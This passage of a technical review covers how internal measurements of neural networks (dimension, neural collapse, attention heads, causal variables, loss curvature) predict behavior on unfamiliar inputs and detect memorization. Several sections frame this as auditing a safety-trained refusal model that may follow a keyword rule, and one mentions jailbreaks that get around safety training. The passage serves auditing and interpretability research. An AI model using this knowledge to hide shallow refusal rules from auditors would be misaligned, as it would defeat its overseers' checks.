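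The estimate may not be a true dimension, though. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, the dimension of a representation cannot rise from one layer to the next. Nearest-neighbor estimates often do rise, which can happen when a layer stretches some distances more than others. The correlation with test error could still be useful, but it would need a different explanation.

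Neural collapse is compression taken to its limit. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image networks long after they had fitted the training set. The activations for each class moved closer and closer to the class average, while the averages themselves spread out at equal distances and angles. They tracked the collapse with

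$$\frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance between class averages. The value approaches zero as the classes shrink to points.

Test accuracy improved over the same period in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median change was only 0.35 points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell for two of the three networks, in one case from 65.0 to 62.4 percent. Networks in practice may also not collapse completely. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* cites measurements of meaningful variation remaining within classes.

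### Why the sign changes

A good example of how compression can help one task and hurt another comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different loss functions, eight networks for each. Then they tested transfer to eight other datasets. These are the results for three of the loss functions on a dataset of 196 kinds of car:

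| Loss function | ImageNet accuracy | Cars, new classifier on frozen network | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.3% |

The loss functions that improved ImageNet accuracy also reduced the variation within each class. ImageNet puts all sports cars in one class, so a network can give every sports car the same representation without losing accuracy on ImageNet. The car dataset is labeled by make, model and year, and a classifier can't recover these from activations that no longer contain them. The loss functions mainly affected the last third of the layers, which probably explains why retraining the whole network removed the difference. Chou and colleagues likewise found that older and newer weights reached similar accuracy after full retraining.

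Compression can help or hurt transfer to new classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, found that neural collapse can extend to classes the network never saw. Pictures of those classes then form tight clusters too, which helps a new classifier that has only a few labeled examples per class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that, on two small image datasets, checkpoints with more collapse on the training set transferred worse. The effect seems to depend on which variation disappears. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that only variation along the directions relevant to the new decision has to be small. For example, a car model is easier to learn from a few pictures if the representation drops the car's color,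 but harder if it drops the shape of the headlights.

The same compression can help with one task on unfamiliar inputs and hurt another. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of one image network. Layers with more collapse were better for recognizing that a picture belonged to no known class (a correlation of 0.77) and worse for learning to classify such pictures (−0.60). They also added a term to the training loss that pushes neighboring activations apart, which reduced collapse and improved transfer to new classes. Because they changed the compression deliberately, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across networks.

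The findings can be set side by side:

| Comparison | Test | What went with better results |
|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues, 14 ImageNet networks | New pictures, same classes | Lower dimension |
| Ansuini and colleagues, true against shuffled labels | New pictures, same classes | Lower dimension |
| Chou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks with similar accuracy | New classes, new classifier | Higher dimension |
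| Harun and colleagues, layers of one network | New classes, new classifier | Less collapse |
| Harun and colleagues, layers of one network | Noticing unfamiliar pictures | More collapse |

The results conflict partly because Ansuini and colleagues compared networks of very different quality, while Chou and colleagues compared networks that had all learned the task well. A network has to discard a lot of irrelevant variation to learn its classes at all, so when some networks have learned well and others badly, the ones with more compact representations tend to be better. Once networks have learned the task well, further compression mostly removes information that only other tasks need.

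They also measured different things. Ansuini and colleagues pooled pictures from all classes and allowed for curvature, while Chou and colleagues measured one or two classes at a time. The choice of measure can change the result a lot. Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal directions to cover 90 percent of the variance in a network whose nearest-neighbor estimate of dimension was about 18. The number of directions also varied across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks.

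Anyone who uses compression as a marker of generalization therefore needs to specify the kind of distribution shift. An auditor of the refusal model might want to know whether it will refuse familiar harms in new wording, can learn a new category of harm from a few examples, or will detect that a request is unlike anything in its training. These results suggest that low-dimensional representations could be a good sign for one of these abilities and a bad sign for another.

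Low dimension would also not reveal whether the model had grouped the 1,000 requests by harmfulness or by keyword.

### A new classifier is not the model's own behavior

In all the transfer experiments, researchers trained a new classifier on labeled examples of the new classes. As with a probe, the classifier's accuracy depends on what information the activations contain, not on whether the network uses it.

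For the refusal model, the equivalent would be to train a classifier on the model's activations for labeled requests involving a new kind of harm. An accurate classifier would help a developer build a monitor, but the model might still comply with the harmful requests, as the coding models in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* mostly did.

The corrupted images were the only test in which Chou and colleagues used the networks' own outputs, and there the geometric measures did worse than ordinary accuracy. This doesn't show that geometry would fail to predict refusals, because corrupting images is a different kind of shift from a keyword rule that stops working. But it does make the 73 percent result weak evidence about refusals. Chou and colleagues call extending their approach to language models an open challenge, although they cite work that uses attention patterns to predict how models behave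 on unfamiliar language tasks.

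## Experiments that predict which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar inputs

The networks in these comparisons differed in how well they transferred, but nobody knew which rules they had learned. Other experiments start from two known rules. Researchers build training data that both rules fit perfectly, train many models on it, and test them on inputs where the rules give different answers. Each model's outputs on these inputs show which rule it follows, and the researchers can check whether measurements on familiar inputs would have predicted that rule.

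This design comes closest so far to the question about safety training, because the keyword rule and a real ability to recognize harm fit the 1,000 requests in the refusal example equally well.

The philosopher Saul Kripke described the same ambiguity in arithmetic. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 might be following "plus", or might be following "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this to language models and argues that many out-of-distribution tests are too close to the training data. Small transformers can handle a slight shift but fail badly at a larger one, so passing the easier test doesn't show which rule they learned, and a useful test needs inputs on which the candidate rules give different answers.

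The variety of a model's training data can affect which rule it learns. In one experiment from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers tied each token to one role during training, so a model could succeed by learning either the general rule or which tokens usually went where. They then tested the models with the roles reversed. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained with larger vocabularies passed.

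### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule labels a string true if

$$o(n)=c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that

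$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every } j$$

Under the nesting rule, no bracket may close before one has opened to match it. The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule labels it true. But its first three symbols include one opening bracket and two closing ones, so the nesting rule labels it false.

| String | Where it appears | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First symbol opens? |
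|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Training | True | True | Yes |
| `()))` | Training | False | False | Yes |
| `())(()` | Unfamiliar test | True | False | Yes |
| `)(()` | Unfamiliar test | True | False | No |

Every training string satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, or neither. The test used 1,000 unfamiliar strings with equal counts but bad nesting. Li and colleagues scored "false" as the right answer, so a model that counts gets 0 percent and one that applies the nesting rule gets 100 percent.

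The models had one, two or three layers and varied in weight decay, number of attention heads, starting weights and the order of the training data. All of them reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models scored exactly 0 percent and 28 scored at least 90 percent. Changing only the starting weights or the data order could move the score by more than 90 percentage points.

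The other 176 models scored above 0 and below 90 percent, and although some were close to 0, many followed neither rule exactly. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing because the models' answers formed distinct clusters, but this slightly overstates the pattern.

None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. As in the grokking experiments, weight decay did not always help. It made the counting rule more common in models with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common in models with two.

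### Hierarchical heads

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, which determines how much information it takes from each. The bracket models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at how each head divided its weight at that marker.

They call a bracket a violation if, by that point, more brackets have closed than opened. In `()))`, the third and fourth brackets are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if some cutoff puts its weights for all the violations on one side and its weights for all the other brackets on the other. For example, a head that gave these four brackets weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.35 would track the violations. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 percent of the strings that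 contain both kinds of bracket. A model can count brackets without locating the violations, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model has learned to nest.

The forecast was that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head labeled more than half of the unfamiliar strings false. But only 68 percent of the models that labeled most of these strings false had such a head. Having a hierarchical head was therefore good evidence that a model followed the nesting rule, but lacking one was much weaker evidence that it followed the counting rule. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can balance brackets even if it attends equally to every token.

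Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on models they had not used for fitting. They compared the hierarchical heads with five general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and with the training settings alone (depth, number of heads and weight decay). The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
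|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random held-out models, the training settings predicted the rule better than the internal measurements did. Their drop to 0.54 on held-out combinations was almost inevitable, because the models in each combination differed only in their random seeds and number of heads, and the number of heads had no significant effect on the rule. The second column is still more useful because it shows that internal measurements can partly separate models with nearly identical training. The attention statistics did this without any reference to nesting, but using them required a large set of models whose behavior was already known.

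### Forming English questions

The second task comes from linguistics. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. This fits two rules, moving the first auxiliary (helping verb) or moving the main clause's auxiliary. The rules disagree about "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) had already compared types of network using training data consistent with both rules.

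Li and colleagues analyzed 79 six-layer models that formed familiar questions perfectly and differed essentially only in their random seeds. They searched the first three layers for attention heads that put more than 0.2 of their weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 models. Of those models, 76 percent favored the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85 percent of all models that favored this rule had such a head.

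This result is weaker than it looks because the heads add little to a simple guess. Judging by the figures, about 53 of the 79 models favored the main-clause rule, so predicting that rule for every model would have been right 67 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent using the heads. The heads do carry information, since only about 8 of the 20 models without one favored the main-clause rule. The AUC was 0.76.

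The marker is also ambiguous. In every familiar sentence, the main auxiliary is the first auxiliary, so a head that finds one also finds the other. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a translation model. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could be responding to doctors or to men, and no familiar sentence could show which. Hierarchical heads in the bracket models are less ambiguous, because familiar strings contain violations that a counting model doesn't need to track.

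### Heads that work against the rule they forecast

Most hierarchical heads in the bracket models were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on violations. Sign-matching heads did so only when the last bracket was a violation, and otherwise put more weight on non-violations. Every unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation.

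Both types of head were associated with nesting. To test whether the models relied on them, Li and colleagues forced all the heads to attend equally to every earlier token. Accuracy fell in models that had violation-detecting heads on the unfamiliar strings, as expected if the heads helped the model to nest. Accuracy rose in models that had sign-matching heads on those strings, so these heads had hindered nesting even though their presence predicted it. They found the same pattern when they ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's weights with its average weights.

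They suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a useful mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay made these heads more common, which is evidence that they aren't left over from early training.

The reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings, which an auditor would not have. When they sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as in the forecasts, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on unfamiliar strings. This may be partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favoring violations on unfamiliar strings. So the experiment shows that a pattern can forecast that a model will follow a rule while making the model less likely to follow it, but most of the heads behind the forecasts may have supported nesting. In the question models, ablating the heads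 changed accuracy on unfamiliar questions by less than one point on average, in either direction.

For auditing, the more important finding may be that ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models had backup circuits that compensated on familiar strings but became unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Even if the refusal model still refuses all 1,000 requests after an auditor ablates a component, that component may matter for other kinds of requests.

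### A shortcut that appears only on unfamiliar inputs

Eighteen models followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They labeled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise, so they scored about 55 percent. From the score alone, they might have seemed halfway between counting and nesting.

These models scored at least 99 percent on familiar strings. The shortcut would have scored only about 75 percent, because it gets all the true strings right but only half of the false ones. The models must have had a better method for familiar strings that did not control their answers to unfamiliar ones.

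Li and colleagues attribute this to a vestigial circuit, which was useful early in training and which the model later learned to suppress, but only on inputs like its training data. All 18 models were among the 30 with one layer and no weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer model ended up counting. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had passed through a stage when their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs matched the shortcut's. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers inferred the circuit from the models' outputs and did not locate it.

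A model may therefore contain more than one rule, and the input can determine which one controls its output. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) searched directly for separate subnetworks for the two rules by pruning question-forming models. In the refusal example, a model could recognize harm in familiar requests but use a rule it learned early in training, such as checking the first word, when a request was strange enough. Even a correct account of how it handled the 1,000 requests would then lead to wrong predictions about the strange ones.

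### Predicting individual answers from causal variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular unfamiliar input correctly, based on how it solved familiar inputs of the same kind. They worked mainly with one larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and did not compare models that had learned different rules.

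One task uses prompts such as "Mary and John were working at the school. John decided to give a book to". The correct completion is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that language models compute the position of the correct name (first or second) as an intermediate variable and use it to choose the answer.

Huang and colleagues located this variable by swapping parts of activations between prompts. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations for two prompts and $P$ projects onto a candidate subspace, the swapped activation is

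$$h_1-Ph_1+Ph_2$$

Suppose the first prompt contains the names "Anna and Tom" and its right answer is Anna, while the right answer to the second prompt is the second name in that prompt. If the subspace holds the position variable, the swap should change the model's answer to the first prompt from Anna to Tom. The researchers searched for the subspace where swaps most reliably had the predicted effect.

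One method, counterfactual simulation, takes the subspace value from a new prompt and inserts it into the model's runs on several familiar prompts that it answers correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name in that prompt, each altered run should also produce the first name in its own prompt. The more often this happens, the more likely the new answer is to be correct. The idea is that if the inserted value does not have its usual effect, the model probably reached its answer some other way.

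Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't require altered runs. The researchers train a linear probe to read the variable from the subspace and use the probability of its most likely value as the score. If the probe assigns similar probabilities to the first and second positions, they predict that the model will answer incorrectly.

They tested both methods on five tasks. Besides the names task, these were judging whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter. They then changed details that should not affect the answer and compared the methods with two alternatives. One was the model's confidence in its output. The other was a probe on the last token of the prompt, a common choice of location that doesn't depend on knowing what the model uses. Here are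 the AUCs on familiar and then changed inputs, for one change per task:

| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| Prices: another currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| Cities: examples all from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
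| Exams: a misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |

The last-token probe was about as good as counterfactual simulation on familiar inputs for most tasks, but it usually lost much more accuracy when the inputs changed. Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of ten such changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent.

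Counterfactual simulation differs from ordinary probing in both its features and its method, so these scores combine the two effects. Huang and colleagues separated them by also training an ordinary probe on the causal features. Across the ten changes, moving the probe from the last token to the causal variable raised the AUC by about 0.07 on average. All of this gain came from the names, prices and cities tasks. In the other two tasks, the causal variable was already at the last token, so the scores were practically the same. Choosing a causal location therefore helps, but much of the overall advantage comes from checking the variable's effects in other prompts.

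Counterfactual simulation also had a small advantage on the task most like safety training. On the reworded Harry Potter requests, it scored 0.77 and the best confidence measure scored 0.74, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated samples.

### Whether a marker has to be causal

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. In their experiments, many features predicted correct answers on familiar inputs, but few still did after the inputs changed, and those few were mostly the ones with causal effects. A feature the model doesn't use may correlate with correct answers only because of a coincidence in the familiar data.

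In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to show what different kinds of evidence can support. A probe that predicts refusals shows only a correlation. An intervention that changes refusals shows a causal effect, but only under the conditions tested, so the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Joshi and colleagues also argue that success on a good practice task, which some researchers would accept as enough to judge a method, supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations, such as the keyword rule, that would also succeed on the practice task but fail on the real one.

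Their argument applies to hierarchical heads too. The heads might correlate with the nesting rule only because the same training runs tend to produce both. Different training could produce the heads without the rule, and one couldn't predict this from the correlation in the original 270 models.

Li and colleagues reply that a forecast can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. They compare it to genetics, where researchers linked red hair to painkiller tolerance by correlation, though nobody supposes that the hair itself causes the tolerance. Forecasts can also be checked directly against what models do, whereas ablations on familiar strings gave little information about unfamiliar ones.

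*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) strengthens their case. It tested several circuits that earlier methods had identified for the names task in GPT-2 small. With the rest of the model ablated, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts the full model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. Restoring some omitted attention heads to one circuit raised the latter share from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on separate prompts. The original circuit accounted well for the model's correct answers but left out much of what causes its errors, and an auditor needs to predict those errors.

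Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that standard ablation tests sometimes ranked a circuit above another of the same size that matched the model's behavior better. These tests replace the signals from the rest of the model, which changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. When the researchers restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed.

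The two lead experiments suggest that a causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good marker. Heads in the question models predicted the rule to some degree, although ablating them changed almost nothing. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer features had strong causal effects but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

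An auditor needs a reason to expect that the link between the marker and the behavior will hold in the audited model. Li and colleagues' correlations provide one if that model resembles the ones they studied. A known mechanism also provides one if it still controls the answer on unfamiliar inputs, but the first-symbol shortcut shows that this isn't guaranteed.

### Applying the methods to a safety-trained model

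Both approaches require researchers to know the possible rules or how the model solves the task in advance. Li and colleagues knew that the choice was between counting and nesting, so they could look for heads that track violations. Huang and colleagues needed a description of how the model solves each task. For the exam questions, they could describe only how a model handles the multiple-choice format, and their method did little better than the model's confidence. Nobody has a list of all the rules that might fit a safety-training set.

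Counterfactual simulation might also miss the keyword rule, because it detects when a familiar mechanism has stopped working normally, and a narrow rule can fail while working exactly as it did in training. Suppose an auditor searched the refusal model for a variable meaning "this request is harmful" and found a subspace that really encoded keywords. Given a harmful request without a keyword, the model would compute "not harmful" and comply. Inserting that value into other runs would reliably produce compliance too. If the auditor took the expected result from the model's own answer, the results would match, and the method would rate the answer as likely to be correct.

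The experiments also used only small models, with at most about 153,000 parameters for the bracket models and about 19 million for the question models. Li and colleagues expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models, and interpretable patterns to be harder to find outside artificial tasks. An auditor of one large model would lack a set of similar models with known failures. Training such a set would be very expensive, and someone would still have to find inputs that reveal which rule each model follows.

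A competition announced in 2026 is testing how well such forecasts work in larger models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. They tried two simple baselines on a model with 8 billion parameters, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 58 percent of the time (±7.5 points), and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 percent of the time (±10 points).

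## Signs of memorized samples inside generative models

Internal measurements have worked best for detecting whether a generative model, one that produces images or text, has stored a particular training example. This is a narrower problem than predicting which rule a model will follow. Researchers can often check the answer by comparing the model's output with its training data, so they can estimate how often a detector is right.

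### Spiky and balanced representations

Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, learn to predict original images from copies with random noise added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. With a finite training set, the model would minimize its training loss by predicting an average of the training images, weighted by how close each one is to the noisy input. A model that did this exactly would only reproduce training images. Real diffusion models can produce new ones because training doesn't always reach that solution.

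Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied the difference in a network with one hidden layer. For an input $x$, its representation and output are

$$h(x)=\max(0,\,W^\top x),\qquad f(x)=W\,h(x)$$

Each column of $W$ holds the weights of one hidden unit. Suppose there are at least as many units as training images, and every two images have a negative inner product. Zhang and colleagues proved that the training loss then has a local minimum in which each image fills one column. If the network receives image $x_i$ with some noise $\sigma\varepsilon$, unit $i$ responds strongly because its weights match the image. The other units compute negative products, which the network sets to zero:

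$$h(x_i+\sigma\varepsilon)\approx(0,\dots,0,\;r_i\,x_i^\top(x_i+\sigma\varepsilon),\;0,\dots,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is a scaling factor. Nearly all the activation is in one unit, which makes the representation spiky.

When there are far more training images than units, the network can't give each image its own unit. Groups of units can instead capture the main ways that similar images vary. Each image then moderately activates many units in its group, so its representation is balanced. If the training set contains many copies of some images, one network can store the duplicates and generalize on the rest. In experiments, a network trained on five photographs of faces stored them in its weights, while a network trained on 10,000 photographs generated new faces.

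The detector adds a little noise to a generated image, runs the network on it without a text prompt, and computes the standard deviation of the activations in an intermediate layer. If this exceeds a threshold, it flags the image as memorized. For example, in a layer with ten units, a memorized image might produce the activations (10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a new image (4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0). The squares add up to 100 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 3 for the memorized image and about 1.5 for the new one.

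Zhang and colleagues compared the detector with earlier methods on three image generators. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of memorized images the method caught when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others:

| What the method uses | Needs the prompt? | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ImageNet model | CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a prompt yields the same image | Yes | 0.498, 2% | – | – |
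| Attention to the prompt | Yes | 0.957, 50% | – | – |
| Predictions with and without the prompt | Yes | 0.986, 96% | – | – |
| Local geometry of the model's output | No | 0.956, 92% | 0.971, 53% | 0.713, 1% |
| Standard deviation of activations | No | 0.987, 96% | 0.995, 91% | 0.998, 98% |

On Stable Diffusion, the new prompt-free detector only matched the best method that uses the prompt, but it took half as long. It outperformed the other prompt-free method, especially on the CIFAR-10 model.

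The comparisons were also fairly easy. For the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models, Zhang and colleagues counted an image as memorized if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, which left out the doubtful cases. For Stable Diffusion, they chose prompts that tend to produce either memorized or new images. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) labels its images similarly and notes that nobody verified them as copies. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses 500 memorized prompts whose corresponding images are known to have duplicates in the training data, so high scores on this set are weak evidence that a detector would find an image that appears there only once.

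A spiky representation also doesn't prove that the input was in the training set. When Zhang and colleagues gave their memorizing network an unseen photograph, the representation was still spiky because the network could respond only with stored photographs similar to it. The output looked like a training image. The spike shows that the network is relying on stored images, which is what matters when an auditor checks the model's own output.

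Concentrated patterns don't always indicate memorization. Zhang and colleagues found that another measure of spikiness, the $\ell_4/\ell_2$ ratio, works about as well as the standard deviation. Raised to the fourth power, it is the same formula as the inverse participation ratio that Doshi and colleagues computed for modular addition, where high values marked the *generalizing* neurons. Each of those neurons concentrated on one frequency, which is part of the general rule, while the image network concentrated on one stored picture. An auditor has to know what a model's activations or weights are concentrated on before treating a high value as a sign of memorization.

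*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) finds that memorized samples tend to activate a few attention heads in the early layers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. These heads behave very differently with and without the prompt, and adding up these differences across the heads gives another detector of memorization.

A measurement can also track memorization in a whole model without predicting it for single images. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how sharply the loss curves when an image changes slightly. They trained generators on sets of 128 to 10,240 images. Average curvature on the training images rose during training and separated from the average on held-out images around the time that copying accelerated. On ImageNet, the held-out loss kept falling even as the models began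 to copy, so checking that loss alone would not have revealed the copying. But once a model was copying heavily, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

### Loss curvature in language models

Large language models can recite long texts. For example, Llama 3.1 70B can produce the whole first Harry Potter book almost word for word from the opening of its first chapter, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Goodfire researchers Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such recitation in the weights, mainly those of OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public.

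The curvature here is with respect to the weights. If the loss is near a minimum and the weights move a small distance $\epsilon$ along a direction $d$ of length 1, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,d^\top H d$$

where $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss. A direction is sharp if $d^\top H d$ is large and flat if it is small. Computing $H$ directly is impractical, because even a single 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix has a million weights and therefore a trillion second derivatives.

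K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) replaces $H$ with two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix:

$$H_W\approx \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations entering the weight matrix, and $g$ measures how sensitive the loss is to each of the matrix's outputs. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of the activation matrix $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, and $u$ an eigenvector of the gradient matrix $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The weight direction $uv^\top$ has a curvature of about $\lambda\mu$, which is large if inputs often activate $v$ and the loss often depends on $u$. Merullo and colleagues estimated both matrices from about 20 million tokens of text.

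Earlier studies had found that memorized examples are sharp, because a small change to the weights that store an example can make the model lose it. On average over many examples, however, the directions used for memorization are flat. Suppose each of 1,000 texts depends on its own weight direction, with a curvature of 100 for that text and zero for the rest. The average curvature of each direction is 0.1. If a grammatical rule uses a direction that has a curvature of only 1 for every text, its average is 1, which is ten times higher. (The local learning coefficient, by contrast, measures the flatness of a whole solution, so it can fall when a network generalizes even if the flat directions within the network store memorized text.)

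The measurements fit this account. In one layer of OLMo-2, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23 percent more strongly than other text did. The other text activated the sharpest tenth 26 percent more strongly than memorized passages did.

### What removing the flat directions did

Merullo and colleagues then edited two weight matrices in each of three late layers. They kept the sharpest directions, which together accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature, and removed the rest. Before the edit, the model recited 99.9 percent of a held-out set of memorized training passages word for word, and the same share of a set of historical quotations. Afterward, it recited only 3.4 percent of the passages and 16.1 percent of the quotations. A comparison method that has to be trained on examples of memorized text cut recitation to 6 percent for the passages, but only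 to 60 percent for the quotations.

The edit had very different effects on other abilities:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then miscalculated the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220. The edited model also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent relative to the original model, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

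Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model memorized sums or does arithmetic by a general method that requires precise weights which few other tasks need. Low average curvature shows that few inputs depend strongly on a direction. This is true of a memorized passage, but it could also be true of a general ability that ordinary text seldom requires.

The evidence is clearer for an image classifier trained with 10 percent of its labels wrong. After a similar edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5 percent of the wrong labels, down from 81.6 percent. It gave the true label for 66.5 percent of the same images, up from 10.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67 to 71.7 percent. As in the label-noise experiments, the network had learned a general solution that the memorized wrong labels were overriding.

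The method still needs some known examples, because Merullo and colleagues used memorized text to choose which layers to edit. The best layers may also vary between models and methods. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows memorization through the training of the Pythia models and finds that the lower layers are most involved.

### One probe for different memorized texts

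Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a probe trained on some memorized texts would recognize another that it had not seen. They used an unseen text because a simple probe can learn to recognize one memorized text by its words, which tells us nothing about memorization in general. Their texts included software licenses, standard lines of code and the "lorem ipsum" placeholder. For each, they wrote a paraphrase in a similar style that the model had not memorized. For example, the license that begins "Permission is hereby granted" became one that begins "Permission is explicitly denied".

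They trained the probe on all the pairs except one and tested it on the pair they had left out. To check how much of its accuracy came from differences in wording, they repeated the test with two sets of unmemorized paraphrases. The measure of memorization is the gap between the two accuracies:

$$g=\text{Acc}(\text{memorized vs. paraphrase})-\text{Acc}(\text{paraphrase vs. second paraphrase})$$

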